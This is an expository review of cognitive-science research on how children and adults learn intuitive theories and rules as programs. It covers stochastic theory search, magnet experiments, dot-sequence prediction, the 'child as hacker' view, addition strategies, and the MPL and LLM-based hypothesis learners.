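Networks that learn from video can also serve as simulators. Wang and colleagues built a system that sends each physics question either to a language model, which reasons in words, or to a video generator, which produces a possible continuation for the language model to inspect. With Gemini 3 Pro as the language model, the generated videos improved accuracy by 10% on questions about how a liquid would have flowed under different conditions. On questions about the properties of bouncing balls, reasoning in words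 did 27% better in one comparison. The system uses the video generator for much the same purpose as a hand-written physics engine, although the generator learned how scenes change from video. Replacing a hand-written engine with learning from video therefore doesn't necessarily mean giving up simulation.

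## Intuitive theories as programs found by search

The experiments on physical intuition do not show how people acquire a theory. *Theory learning as stochastic search in the language of thought* (Ullman, Goodman and Tenenbaum, 2012) models a child's learning as a search through possible theories. The learner makes random changes to its current theory and tends to keep those that help the theory explain the evidence better.

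### Laws and hidden categories

Suppose a child has ten pieces of metal that look the same. Three are magnets, five are iron and two are aluminium. Magnets attract or repel each other and attract iron, but two pieces of iron do nothing to each other, and the aluminium doesn't interact with any of the pieces.

The child could memorise which of the 45 possible pairs interact, but that would not help predict what an eleventh piece will do. In this model, a *theory* is a set of laws and the hidden categories they mention. A child who knows that magnets interact with magnets and with iron needs only ten labels to predict all 45 pairs. If a new piece attracts some iron, the child can conclude that it is a magnet and predict how it will behave with everything else.

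A theory also differs from a single concept such as "red square", which anyone can apply by looking at one object. Nobody can see which pieces are magnets, because a magnet is defined by how the laws say magnets behave, and the laws are themselves stated in terms of magnets. The child therefore has to discover the laws and the categories together, which Ullman and colleagues call a chicken-and-egg problem.

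### Generating and scoring theories

The model represents theories in a simple logical language. Every law has the form "something is true if certain conditions are true". Candidate laws come from a *grammar*, which here means a set of rules for building laws through random choices. The grammar includes 16 law templates that are useful in many domains. One is "X is related to Y if X is related to Z and Z is related to Y". When the relation is "is a", the resulting law implies that a canary is an animal because a canary is a bird and a bird is an animal.

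The prior of a theory is the product of the probabilities of the choices made in building it. Each choice multiplies the product by a number below one, so shorter theories have higher priors.

A theory predicts nothing until the learner decides which objects belong to which categories. Its likelihood therefore depends on these assignments:

P(D | T) = Σ P(D | M) × P(M | T)

Here T is the theory, D is the data, and M is one way of assigning the objects to categories. The sum covers every possible assignment, but the working model uses only the best one it finds. P(M | T) is higher for assignments that put few objects in the hidden categories.

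The search changes part of the current theory at random, for example by adding a law, deleting one or replacing a condition. It accepts the new theory T′ with probability

min(1, r^β), where r = [P(T′ | D) / P(T | D)] × [Q(T | T′) / Q(T′ | T)]

Q is the probability of proposing one theory from the other, and this part of the formula corrects for some changes being easier to propose than to reverse. The learner always accepts a change with r above 1 and sometimes accepts a worse one, which helps it escape from a theory that no small change can improve. The exponent β rises slowly during the search, a technique called *simulated annealing*, so the learner gradually accepts fewer of the worse changes. When β is 1, the learner accepts a change with r = 1/4 one time in four. If β reached 3, it would accept it only one time in 64.

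### Inventing the idea of a magnet

Suppose the learner begins with a single law about the ten pieces of metal:

```
interacts(X, Y) if f(X) and f(Y)
```

The letter f stands for a category that the grammar supplies without any meaning. An inner search moves objects in and out of f to find the assignment that fits best. Here it puts all three magnets and all five pieces of iron in f. The theory then predicts all 18 interactions that occur, but it also predicts ten that never do, all between pieces of iron.

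The learner can remove these errors by adding two laws and a second blank category:

```
interacts(X, Y) if f(X) and g(Y)
interacts(X, Y) if interacts(Y, X)
```

The inner search can now move the iron from f to g, leaving only magnets in f. The learner has then separated magnets from iron, although nobody named either category or pointed out an example.

The larger theory has a lower prior, so adopting it is worthwhile only with enough evidence. Ullman and colleagues assume that the learner sees a random sample of the true facts. This assumption favors theories that allow fewer possibilities, as it favored the double-square program. The table shows results for three magnets and different amounts of iron when the learner sees each interacting pair once. The second category and its laws take 6 bits to encode, a number invented for this example.

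| Pieces of iron | Pairs that interact | Pairs predicted with one category | Bits saved by a second category | Posterior of two-category theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 1.4 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 12 | 15 | 3.9 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 15 | 21 | 7.3 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 18 | 28 | 11.5 | 0.98 |

With one piece of iron, treating it as a magnet causes no errors, because there is no other iron for it to fail to attract. As the number of pieces increases, this treatment makes more false predictions, until the longer theory becomes more probable. In Ullman and colleagues' simulations, the learner likewise usually settled on one category when there was little iron, and found the full theory more often as the amount increased.

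Ullman and Tenenbaum discuss an objection, associated with Fodor, that the learner invents nothing. If every possible theory is already among its hypotheses, learning only moves probability between ideas it already has. They reply that a child considers very few theories at a time, perhaps only one, and that being able to express an idea is different from having had it. English could express Shakespeare's lines before he wrote them. This is a reasonable defence of calling the categories f and g new, since they had no meaning until the search gave them one. But the learner can never reach an idea that its grammar cannot express, so Fodor's objection remains unanswered for the grammar itself.

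### Sudden jumps and the order of ideas

Ullman and colleagues ran the magnetism model 70 times, for 1,600 steps each. It found the correct theory or a logical equivalent in 50 runs and a partial theory in the others. They also ran it 60 times on a small taxonomy of living things, where it had to learn that categories nest and that properties pass down from a category to its members. It found both laws in 52 runs and only one in the other eight. The taxonomy task was easier in one respect, because the researchers supplied the laws that connected the hidden relations to observable statements.

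In individual runs, the score stayed level for long periods and then jumped. In the magnetism example, the model treats "a interacts with b" and "b interacts with a" as separate facts, so a law that links f to g covers only one direction. The law that reverses the order adds nothing to a theory with one category. Neither law helps much alone, so the learner can seem stuck until it has both. The average over all runs rose smoothly, which suggests that averaging over many children could hide each child's sudden advances.

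The learner usually grouped magnets and iron together first and separated them later, though the order varied. The psychologist Susan Carey has described similar changes in childhood, in which one concept splits into two. In the model, the broad category tends to come first because it needs only one law and explains most of the data. Annealing also makes theories change often and wildly early in the search and become more stable later.

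These are only resemblances to child development, and they are weak evidence for this particular search because almost any learner that changes its rules one at a time would show jumps. A more distinctive prediction is that a child who has already seen all the necessary evidence may still need time to find the theory that explains it.

### Children with unmarked magnets

*Sticking to the Evidence* (Bonawitz, Ullman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether children can work out categories and laws together. The researchers showed 75 children, mostly aged four and five, a blue block, a yellow block, and six identical blocks that had "lost" their blue and yellow covers. Each of the six stuck to one of the coloured blocks and repelled the other. The children guessed the colour of each block, then predicted what would happen when two blue blocks, two yellow blocks, or one of each met.

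Only two of the eight possible sets of answers fit the evidence. Either blocks of the same colour stick and blocks of different colours repel, or the reverse. Fifty of the 75 children gave one of these two sets, compared with about 19 expected from guessing.

The researchers then showed 47 of the children one more collision that settled the question. For 28 children, the blocks behaved like real magnets, and correct answers rose from 6 to 13. For the other 19, the experimenter secretly forced the blocks to do the opposite, and correct answers rose from 9 to 15. Many children could therefore combine one new observation with what they had seen before. The lower success rate with real magnets fits a bias towards expecting things to stick, and the model matched the children better when Bonawitz and colleagues added this bias to its prior.

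In this experiment, the children knew from the start that there were two kinds of block. In a second experiment, children had to work out the number. They watched seven blocks that lit up when certain pairs touched, then said whether there were one, two or three kinds. Eleven of 14 children were correct when there were two kinds, and 9 of 14 when there were three. But with three kinds, the children sorted the blocks no better than chance, so they had learned only part of the theory. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that remembering every block was too demanding, and they note that a Bayesian learner can infer how many kinds exist before it knows what belongs in each. They concede that a simpler model could learn this domain, so the main advantage of theirs is that it could apply to others.

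### What infants may start with

The magnetism learner began with no laws, but it already represented the world as separate objects that could interact. Ullman and Tenenbaum suggest that the start-up library supplies such ideas. They identify this library with *core knowledge*, the expectations about objects, agents, space, time, number and social relations that appear very early in infancy and may be innate.

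They propose that the library contains programs rather than statements such as "solid objects cannot pass through each other". In a simple game-style simulator, one function checks whether two objects are about to overlap and, if so, changes their paths. The expectation that objects do not vanish or jump from place to place needs no separate code, because it follows from the simulator updating each object's position by a small amount at every step. For agents, the library would contain a planner that chooses actions by weighing the reward of a goal against the effort of reaching it. An infant with this planner would expect people to take a direct route to something they want.

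A simulator with crude object shapes can reproduce many of the physical expectations of four-month-old infants. A library containing such a simulator would therefore be enough to produce these expectations, but this doesn't show that infants are born with one. Four months is long enough to learn something, and V-JEPA learned some similar expectations from video.

An infant with this library still has a lot to learn. Using a physics program, the infant can discover how heavy an object is, how gravity works or how weight relates to size without changing the program's basic structure. Learning about magnetism or biology requires new concepts and laws. Ullman and Tenenbaum think that the core programs persist throughout life and provide parts for these later theories. Other psychologists, including Alison Gopnik, argue that even infants' earliest ideas are theories that experience can overturn.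 Evolution would have had to find the library through a search of its own, and Ullman and Tenenbaum suggest that methods in which programs mutate and compete could provide a first account of how this happened.

### Predicting the next dot

If people search for programs, their guesses should reflect programs even in an unfamiliar task. In *Human spatiotemporal pattern learning as probabilistic program synthesis*, Mills, Tenenbaum and Cheyette asked 50 adults to predict where a dot would appear next on a screen. Each person saw 20 sequences of 21 dots, drawn from a set of 50 sequences that included spirals, zigzags, polygons and staircases. After each guess, the task either revealed the next dot or allowed another try, up to four in all.

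The researchers' program-learning model had primitives for moving, turning, repeating and doing arithmetic. For example, it could represent a square as

```
Repeat(Concat(Move(), Turn(1)), 4)
```

which means "move, then turn 90 degrees, four times". They compared it with three rivals. One fitted a linear equation to the dots, another fitted a single type of curve, and a third could combine several types of curve into a more complex one.

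On average, people predicted 12 of the 20 dots correctly on their first try. Their mistakes formed clusters. For instance, after three dots formed a right angle, guesses gathered around three points, each a sensible continuation. One would expect this if different people had different programs in mind, whereas a learner that averaged over the possibilities would guess somewhere between those points.

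The program model predicted people's guesses much better than any rival did. Its advantage was smaller in predicting which sequences people found hard, where its errors correlated with people's at 0.56, compared with 0.50 for the model that combined curves. Early in a sequence, it also predicted too readily that the dot would keep going straight. All the sequences had some geometric regularity, which suits a language with turns and repeats. The study is therefore good evidence that people use structured hypotheses, but weaker evidence that they use this set of primitives. *Learning sequential patterns from graphical programs* used a similar game, Track-A-Mole, and also found that people often need only a few observations to predict a program's movements, and that features related to a program's complexity predict how easy it is to learn.

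*Spatiotemporal Program Learning in Human Adults, Children, and Monkeys* extended the dot task to young children and rhesus macaques. Adults and children aged four to seven learned many structured sequences. The monkeys and three-year-olds succeeded mostly on lines and other smoothly changing paths.

| Group | Sequences learned | Best description of strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | Many structured patterns | Program learning |
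| Children aged 4 to 7 | Many structured patterns | Program learning |
| Children aged 3 | Mostly lines and smooth paths | Varied, but closer to the monkeys than to adults |
| Macaques | Mostly lines and smooth paths | Continuing the dot's most recent motion in a straight line |

The project's page, *Spatiotemporal Program Learning*, reports that only two macaques took part, though both had extensive training. Two animals are too few to establish what the species can't do. The result for children is also less settled than the table suggests. *Connecting the dots*, an earlier summary of the research by Mills, Coates and colleagues (2024), found that a model of intermediate complexity fitted the children best overall.

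The change around age four is hard to interpret. Three-year-olds already speak in sentences and understand a good deal about other people's goals. If they cannot yet learn programs, then program learning cannot explain how they acquired this knowledge. But they may have the ability and not apply it to dots on a screen, or they may have trouble remembering the earlier dots. The researchers list as open questions how children acquire this ability and how they learn when to use it. People's advantage over monkeys could also have other explanations. A Nautilus article about research into how primates see shapes describes one possibility, that people are better at integrating information and recognising a familiar shape in a new context, which need not involve a symbolic language.

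### Other models and chosen primitives

A model's success can depend on the primitives its designers choose, and one remedy is to compare different sets. Piantadosi and colleagues did this with a game in which people learned the meaning of an invented word, such as "wudsy", from examples. The word might mean "blue or small, but not both" or "the same shape as a yellow object". The researchers gave Bayesian models different sets of logical primitives and measured which set best matched people's progress and mistakes. This method can test the choice of primitives, but only among the sets that researchers include.

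Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, gave the same game to large language models, with the objects described in words. These networks had no built-in logical primitives such as AND, OR and NOT. Across four experiments, the networks matched human behaviour at least as well as the Bayesian models, which had been the best available. The networks also made different predictions about the rules people infer, so Loo and colleagues think it unlikely that they simply carry out the Bayesian method in another form.

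This seriously challenges the idea of a language of thought with logical primitives, because success at this game was some of the best evidence for it. The result shows that a model can fit people's answers well without having those primitives built in. It doesn't show how children acquire logical concepts, since language models learn from far more language than any child hears, written by people who already had those concepts. It also doesn't show that the networks lack symbols, because they could have developed something similar during training.

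The choice of language also affects whether learners end up with the same theory. Ullman and Tenenbaum note that different random searches will eventually converge if the learners share a hypothesis space and the same kind of evidence. Without both, convergence may be unlikely or impossible. The same conditions affect whether a machine would share human concepts.

### Too many programs

The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. A language with 20 commands allows 400 sequences of two commands, 3.2 million of five and about 10 trillion of ten. Many of these are not valid programs, but the number of valid ones still grows too quickly for a learner to check them all.

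Neural networks can be trained without checking every possibility because a small change to a weight usually changes the output only slightly, and the training algorithm can calculate which direction reduces the error. Changing one symbol in a program can ruin it, and the ruined program gives little indication of what to try next. Ullman and colleagues reduce this problem with templates that make useful laws much more likely to come up in the search. They found the templates crucial for learning in a reasonable time, but did not explain where a child would get them, beyond suggesting that a learner could create one by removing the specific terms from a law that had worked well. Their logical language is also too limited to express everything a two-year-old knows about physics or psychology, and a richer language would be harder to search.

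In the dot experiment, the program model kept 20 candidate programs after each new dot and tried to revise each one 100,000 times, for a total of two million attempts. People took a median of 46 minutes for about 400 dots, or roughly seven seconds per dot. This comparison doesn't refute Mills and colleagues' account, because they were testing which hypotheses people favor, not how quickly people find them. But nobody supposes that a person consciously tries two million programs in seven seconds, and the model does not explain how people manage with fewer.

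Children's wrong answers also differ from random edits. Asked why clouds don't fall down, a child might say that the sun is holding them up, but would not normally give a true but irrelevant answer, such as that clouds are bigger than ladybirds. Ullman and Tenenbaum conclude that children avoid most useless hypotheses without having to generate and reject them, and they consider it an open question how a computer could do this. In 2020 they reported that even the more efficient methods could write only very short programs, closer to fragments of a theory than a whole one. One proposed answer is that children revise their ideas with particular goals in mind, as programmers revise code.

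## The child as hacker

The random search described in the last section scores every theory by its simplicity and fit, and changes it without a plan. Human programmers judge code by many more standards and usually know why they are changing it. In *The Child as Hacker*, Rule and colleagues propose that children learn much as these programmers work. The paper uses *hacking* in its older sense of taking whatever code is available and continually improving it, partly for pleasure, rather than breaking into computers.

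### What makes mental code better

Rule and colleagues list 16 ways code can be good, including being accurate, short, fast, clear, easy to reuse, elegant or fun. Improving code in one way can make it worse in another. For example, the fastest program is usually not the easiest to write. Practical systems therefore often keep several solutions to the same problem, each suited to a different need.

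The essay also lists ten techniques for improving code. *Debugging* is running a program to find and fix its mistakes. *Refactoring* is reorganising a program without changing what it computes. In a simplified version of one of the essay's examples, a child remembers some facts about her family:

```
uncle(Tom, Ann)
uncle(Tom, Ben)
uncle(Raj, Ann)
uncle(Raj, Ben)
```

If she also knows who is whose brother and parent, she can replace these facts with a rule:

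```
uncle(X, Z) if brother(X, Y) and parent(Y, Z)
```

The rule gives the same answers about her own family and also works for families she has never met, except for uncles by marriage. If she then defines aunts, cousins and grandparents from the same few terms, she has written a library for kinship. The most ambitious technique is to invent a new language that makes a class of problems easier to express.

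A hacker also chooses her own goals. She might make a program faster when everyone else wants it more accurate, then get bored or stuck and return to it much later. Rule and colleagues suggest that children's learning can also look random because other people can't see the goals behind it. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test. A hidden goal that keeps changing could explain almost any behaviour unless researchers can find out independently what the child is trying to do.

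The table compares this view with two related ones.

| | Child as scientist | Search for the shortest program | Child as hacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the child learns | Theories of causes | Programs that explain the data | Any useful program, including procedures such as tying a knot |
| What counts as an improvement | Accuracy, generality and simplicity | Better fit and shorter code | All of these, and also speed, clarity, reuse and others |
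| How the child improves it | Gathering and explaining evidence | Mostly random changes or checking programs in order | Many techniques, chosen to suit the problem and the current goal |

Rule and colleagues regard the view of the child as hacker as compatible with the view of the child as scientist, since building a causal theory is one kind of programming. But the hacker view makes predictions of its own. Children should often change their beliefs without any new evidence, as a programmer can improve code without new data. They should sometimes prefer a longer or less accurate program because, for example, it is easier to take apart and reuse. Large changes in their thinking should usually build up from small, structured ones. These predictions were largely untested when the essay appeared in 2020.

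### Five ways to add 2 and 5

The essay's main example is how young children learn to add small numbers. Adults usually teach a method called *sum*, in which the child counts out each number on her fingers and then counts all the fingers. With practice, many children switch on their own to *min*, in which they start from the larger number and count up by the smaller. The table shows each strategy applied to 2 + 5, and the last column gives the average over all 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9.

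| Strategy | What the child counts | Counts for 2 + 5 | Average counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | "1, 2", then "1, 2, 3, 4, 5", then "1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7" | 14 | 20 |
| Shortcut sum | "1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7" | 7 | 10 |
| Counting on from the first number | "3, 4, 5, 6, 7" | 5 | 5 |
| Min | "6, 7" | 2 | 3.5 |
| Retrieval | Nothing, because she remembers the answer | 0 | 0 |

Sum is easy to teach because it repeats a counting routine that the child already knows, but it is slow because she counts every finger twice. Shortcut sum removes the repetition by having her keep a running total as she raises her fingers. However, she then has to track both the total so far and how much of the second number she has counted, which puts more strain on her memory and makes mistakes more likely.

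The next improvement depends on watching the program run. When the child adds 2 and 5 by shortcut sum, she first counts "1, 2" to reach a number she already knew, so she can skip that part and start from 2. Programmers make the same kind of change when they find redundant work in a record of a program's steps.

To reach min, the child has to start from 5 instead of 2. She can justify this if she notices that the order of the numbers doesn't affect the answer. Shortcut sum may help her notice, because every finger adds one to the total whichever number it belongs to. But Rule and colleagues report that children often swap the numbers before they understand that the order never matters, so some may find the strategy without knowing why it works. Min also requires the child to judge quickly which number is larger, a skill she can reuse from her mental library.

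Finally, the child can save time by remembering answers she has already worked out, as a programmer might store the results of a slow calculation. It is less certain that everyone ends up relying on memory. First graders take about 0.4 seconds longer to answer for each extra unit in the smaller number, as they would if they were using min. For adults, the figure is about 0.02 seconds, which many researchers consider too fast for counting. *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting* (Thevenot and Barrouillet, 2020) defends the view that adults still count, but quickly and automatically.

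The psychologist Robert Siegler and his colleagues showed that children keep several strategies in use, rather than switching as soon as they find a better one. They choose between them from problem to problem, taking account of speed, memory and the risk of error. This fits the comparison with programmers, who also keep more than one solution to a problem.

According to Rule and colleagues, most models that look for short, accurate programs would treat sum as a good solution, because it is concise and always gives the right answer. Those criteria give no reason to prefer min, which needs an extra comparison and gives the same answers, but adding speed as a criterion does. However, a model can favor faster programs without revising its own code, so the fact that children become faster is not enough to show that they learn like hackers.

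### Rewriting a strategy or choosing a new one

In *Rational cascades in strategy discovery*, Giles, Perfors and Mollica object that children often have little insight into their own strategies, and that there is no evidence that they rewrite them. They also argue that rewriting does not explain why practice matters, because a learner that improves its code by inspecting it could keep improving without solving any more problems.

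Their alternative is a Bayesian model that chooses among whole strategies. It builds them from a few primitives for counting, comparing numbers and choosing between two actions. The prior favors simple strategies, and the likelihood favors accurate, fast ones. The model's practice problems resemble those in a study by Siegler and Jenkins, in which children began with numbers up to 5 and later got harder problems such as 3 + 22.

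The model failed at first because it started by counting on from the first number and then moved to min, skipping the two strategies that children use earlier. Counting on from the first number was the simplest strategy in its language. This also weakens the argument that a search for short programs would stop at sum, because the shortest strategy depends on the primitives.

Giles and colleagues then added a period of teaching. During teaching, the model infers the teacher's strategy by scoring candidates on how well they match the teacher's response times. It optimises for speed only after the teaching ends. The model learns sum from the teacher, then moves to shortcut sum when it starts practising alone, because shortcut sum is quicker but still resembles the teacher's strategy. With more practice, it moves to counting on from the first number and then to min. The published paper, *A rational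 cascade from teaching explains strategy discovery in development*, reports the same order whether the pressure is for speed or accuracy.

The model shows that children could go through these stages without editing their strategies, but not that they do, because both accounts predict the same well-known sequence. The argument from insight is also weaker than it looks, because a child might revise a procedure without being able to report it, just as people follow many grammatical rules that they can't describe. The two accounts differ more clearly over what should happen when practice stops. Evidence that children discover better strategies while merely thinking about addition would favor rewriting, while evidence that their discoveries depend on how much they practise and what their teacher showed them would favor the rival account.

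Children also improve on their own at tasks other than addition. In *Children spontaneously discover efficient solutions to a difficult sorting task*, Yang, Thompson and Kidd asked children to arrange animated bunnies by height when the heights were hidden. The children found efficient methods without being taught them. This supports the idea that children look for better procedures, but either account of addition could be extended to explain this result.

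### Learning rules about lists

The 2020 essay described a theory of learning but did not include a working model. Rule first attempted one in a doctoral thesis that year, and a later version appears in *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2024). The task in both is to discover a hidden rule that turns one list of numbers into another. The rules can involve sorting, counting, selecting or repeating, so the task tests whether people can learn procedures as well as categories.

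In the 2024 study, each rule came with 11 trials. On every trial, a participant saw a new input list, typed the whole output list they expected, and then saw the correct answer. All the earlier examples stayed on the screen. Two of the rules show how much the difficulty varied:

- The *doubling rule* turns [1, 3, 9, 7] into [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7]. Nearly everyone learned it within three examples.
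- The *rearranging rule* turns [7, 9, 0, 2, 6, 8, 3, 4, 6] into [0, 9, 7, 4, 6, 3]. It takes the third, second and first numbers, adds a 4, then takes the fifth and seventh numbers. About half the participants never learned it.

Rule and colleagues analysed data from 389 people on 100 rules, with about 16 people attempting each rule. On average, people got 52% of the answers right, although a random answer would almost never be correct. Average accuracy ranged from 4% on the hardest rule to 87% on the easiest. Within eight trials, 99 of the 100 rules were learned by at least one person, but only two were learned by everyone who tried them.

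Among the 259 participants who gave a clear account of their programming experience, those who had never programmed did nearly as well as those with substantial experience, scoring 49% compared with 53%. The non-programmers made up 58% of this group. The researchers excluded 106 people who seemed not to be trying, partly because of their low scores, which could have made the average too high. But when they repeated the study with participants from another website, they excluded only one person and found even higher accuracy.

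The results also suggest that a rule's length is only part of what makes it hard to learn. Rule's thesis found that length alone predicted how well people learned a rule, but the predictions improved greatly with the addition of features such as counting, recursion (solving a problem by applying a procedure to a smaller version of the same problem) and how easily the examples reveal each part of the rule. The rearranging rule is long, for example, but someone who compares the input and output carefully can find each part of it.

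### Programs that memorise and generalise

The 2024 model, MPL (MetaProgram Learner), searches for *metaprograms*, programs whose steps revise other programs. It has ordinary primitives, such as "take the first element", and eight *metaprimitives*, operations that change code. One metaprimitive stores examples, another divides a problem into smaller versions of itself, and a third finds what several rules have in common.

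MPL can learn the doubling rule with a three-step metaprogram. The outline below uses one example, and [1 | 3, 9, 7] means a list that starts with 1 and continues with 3, 9, 7.

```
# Step 1: memorise the example
F[1, 3, 9, 7] = [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7]

# Step 2: break it into smaller examples of the same rule
F[1 | 3, 9, 7] = [1, 1 | F[3, 9, 7]]
F[3 | 9, 7]    = [3, 3 | F[9, 7]]
F[9 | 7]       = [9, 9 | F[7]]
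F[7]           = [7, 7 | F[]]
F[]            = []

# Step 3: keep what the lines share and replace what differs
F[x | rest] = [x, x | F[rest]]
F[]         = []
```

After step 1, the program is only a lookup table, so it can't handle a new list. Step 2 makes the program longer, but the added lines expose a pattern. In step 3, a method called *anti-unification* compares the lines. One line has 1 where the next two have 3 and 9, so the method replaces these numbers with a variable, x. It uses the same variable for both numbers at the start of the output because they change together. The resulting program can double a list of any length. For [4, 2], it writes 4, 4, applies itself to [2] to write 2, 2, and stops when the list is empty.

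The rearranging rule needs only the steps that memorise and generalise. Suppose the learner sees the example above and then a second one, in which [1, 7, 8, 2, 5, 6, 1] becomes [8, 7, 1, 4, 5, 1]. The first number of the output is 0 in one example and 8 in the other, and only the third number of the input changes in the same way, so these two positions must be linked. The fourth number of the output is 4 both times, so it stays fixed. The fourth number of the input is also 2 both times, so a strict comparison would wrongly require every input to have a 2 there. A third example with a different number in that position corrects this mistake. This is one reason a long rule can take more examples to learn even when the metaprogram behind it is short.

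Memorising everything is itself a very short metaprogram, so a learner that looked only for short metaprograms might never generalise. MPL therefore considers the length of the metaprogram and of the program it produces. In slightly simplified notation, the prior is

P(H) ∝ √(P(metaprogram) × P(resulting program))

In description length, the prior averages the length of the metaprogram and the length of the program it gives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorising the examples takes a metaprogram of 3 bits and gives a program of 61 bits, an average of 32. The doubling rule takes a metaprogram of 9 bits and gives a program of 23 bits, an average of 16, so the prior favours it even though its metaprogram is longer. When Rule and colleagues removed either part of the prior, MPL did much worse.

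Metaprograms make search easier because the examples already contain much of the program. An ordinary search has to find each symbol by trial and error, whereas anti-unification takes many of them directly from the examples in one step. In about 83% of cases, the metaprogram MPL found was at least as simple as the program it produced, and simpler expressions are easier to find.

### Search steps and thinking time

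The closest comparison is with Fleet, a learner that makes random changes to ordinary programs. Fleet can express the same programs as MPL but has no metaprimitives. In one test with ten examples of each rule, the best hypotheses MPL found in 5,000 steps were, on average, more probable than the best Fleet found in five million.

MPL and Fleet both matched people's overall performance well when they could take 500,000 steps on every trial. When Rule and colleagues cut this to 5,000 steps, Fleet learned far fewer rules, but MPL still learned at least 84% as many. Three other program learners did no better than the weakest quarter of people, even with a lot of computation. Codex, an early language model for code, learned about as many rules as a person at the top of that quarter, but newer language models are much more capable.

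To decide how many steps are realistic, Rule and colleagues looked at how long people took to respond. Three-quarters of responses came within 29.5 seconds. In that time, a person could manage about 3,000 to 6,000 mental steps if each takes 5 to 10 milliseconds, but only 30 to 60 if each takes half a second to a second. MPL's learning rate stayed within the human range even with 20 steps per trial, although it was lower than with 5,000.

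These estimates depend on treating one step of MPL as comparable to one step of thought. A step that compares every memorised line does more work than a step that changes one symbol, so counting steps makes MPL look somewhat more efficient than it is. MPL's advantage over Fleet is probably too large for this alone to explain, but the comparison with human thinking time is much rougher.

With 500,000 steps per trial, MPL found non-recursive solutions to non-recursive problems in 97% of runs, but recursive solutions to recursive problems in only 34%. It never predicted an answer correctly on 12 rules, all of them recursive, and it had no suitable metaprimitive for 11 of them. The 12 included finding the largest number in a list, adding the numbers up and reversing their order, and people scored well above 50% on these three.

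Rule and colleagues designed most of the 100 rules around kinds of reasoning that MPL could use, because they wanted to compare learning with and without that reasoning. MPL's success is therefore convincing evidence that the right techniques can shorten a search enormously, but it doesn't show which techniques people have or how they acquire them. MPL's failures on recursive rules suggest that people have a wider range of techniques than MPL, as its designers expected.

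MPL also leaves out much of what makes a hacker different from other programmers. It combines several techniques flexibly, but it judges its programs by simplicity and fit to the data. It doesn't choose its own goals, prefer fast or elegant code for its own sake, or invent a new language when the old one is inadequate, so those parts of the theory remain a metaphor. The experiment also tested adults rather than children.

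### Hypotheses in English and Python

MPL's designers had to decide in advance which techniques it would need. Piriyakulkij and colleagues avoid this by using a language model to generate hypotheses. Their learner, described earlier for its account of number categories, pairs a short English sentence with Python code that implements it. Related methods had appeared by 2024. *Schema* (2026), which uses the approach to model whole environments, cites a system called Hypothesis Search that turned a language model's suggestions into code and checked them against examples.

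The learner keeps a small pool of hypotheses and updates it after each example:

1. The language model, GPT-4, reads the examples and the current pool, then proposes new or revised hypotheses.
2. The learner runs the code of each hypothesis on the examples.
3. It weights each hypothesis by Bayes' rule, using the length of the English sentence for the prior and the results of the code for the likelihood.
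4. It drops improbable hypotheses and copies probable ones to fill the pool.

Suppose the learner has seen [9, 2] become [9, 9, 2, 2] and is considering two sentences:

- "Repeat each element twice" (4 words)
- "Repeat each element as many times as the list has elements" (11 words)

Both sentences fit because the list has two elements. The prior for these list rules is inversely proportional to the sentence's length, so the shorter sentence is 11/4, or 2.75, times as probable, and its posterior is 0.73. In the next example, [1, 3, 9, 7] becomes [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7]. The longer sentence fails here because it would repeat each number four times. If the learner allows a 1% chance that any example is mistaken, this example favors the shorter sentence by 99 to 1, which raises the ratio to about 272 and the posterior to more than 0.99.

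Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the learner on all 250 list rules in the benchmark, including 150 that the 2024 study had left out of its model comparison. The learner made only five proposals after each example, but its accuracy across the rules matched people's far more closely than did that of the earlier metaprogram model given 500,000 steps. A version that processed all the examples together instead of one at a time matched people less well, which suggests that the order of learning matters.

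This comparison is less one-sided than it looks from the numbers. The 2024 study chose its 100 rules because a small set of primitives could express them. The other 150 can need primitives that the earlier model lacks, while Python can express any of them easily. The new learner had a smaller advantage in a separate comparison of trial-by-trial learning on 100 rules. It matched people's progress best on 70, while the metaprogram model and the version that saw all the examples together each did best on about half of the other 30.

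Five proposals from GPT-4 also can't be equated with five steps of MPL, because GPT-4 performs a vast number of calculations to write each one, after training on more text than anyone could read. The result shows that good suggestions can replace a long search, but it doesn't show that the whole process takes little computation, or how a person's brain could produce such suggestions in a few seconds.

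### Too much thinking

More computation should help a learner find the right rule, but it does not always make the learner behave more like a person. Piriyakulkij and colleagues examined this with the game Zendo, in which players build arrangements of coloured shapes and learn whether each one follows a hidden rule. After seven rounds, people judged eight new arrangements and were more accurate on those that broke the rule than on those that followed it. Their computational learner reproduced this pattern, but a language model on its own did not.

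The learner also chooses what to build. From the arrangements suggested by the language model, it picks the one with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one whose result should change its beliefs most. Suppose it has four equally probable hypotheses that make definite predictions. If two predict that an arrangement follows the rule and two predict that it doesn't, the result will provide one bit of information. If the split is three to one, it will provide 0.81 bits on average, and if all four agree, it will provide none.

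The learner fitted people better than a Bayesian model designed for these data, but past a certain point, more computing made the fit worse. Piriyakulkij and colleagues take this as a sign that people make good use of limited resources. That may be right, but people also make mistakes because they are distracted or misremember an arrangement. Whatever causes their errors, a model that becomes more accurate than people will stop matching them.

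The number categories provide a more direct test of limited resources, because the original experiment varied people's mental load. Some participants had to remember three unrelated numbers while they learned, which made them cling more strongly to the first pattern they noticed. The model showed the same effect when its pool shrank from 70 hypotheses to 20. This correspondence between mental load and pool size is harder to explain as ordinary carelessness.

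### Explaining human guesses or borrowing them

A language model learns from text that people wrote, including many descriptions of patterns and a lot of code. If it suggests "repeat each element twice" before stranger rules that fit equally well, this may be because people have written similar things more often. The learner's guesses would then match people's partly because the model learned from human writing. Piriyakulkij and colleagues accept that the language model encodes some human priors and treat this as an advantage.

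A narrower worry is that GPT-4 may have seen the benchmark itself, which is public. Rule and colleagues had the same concern about Codex, so they also tested it on newly generated examples and found similar performance. Piriyakulkij and colleagues describe no such check for GPT-4. But memorised answers would not easily explain their results, because language models alone neither solved the problems well nor matched people. A model that had memorised the answers should also do well on rules that people find difficult, which would worsen the fit to human performance.

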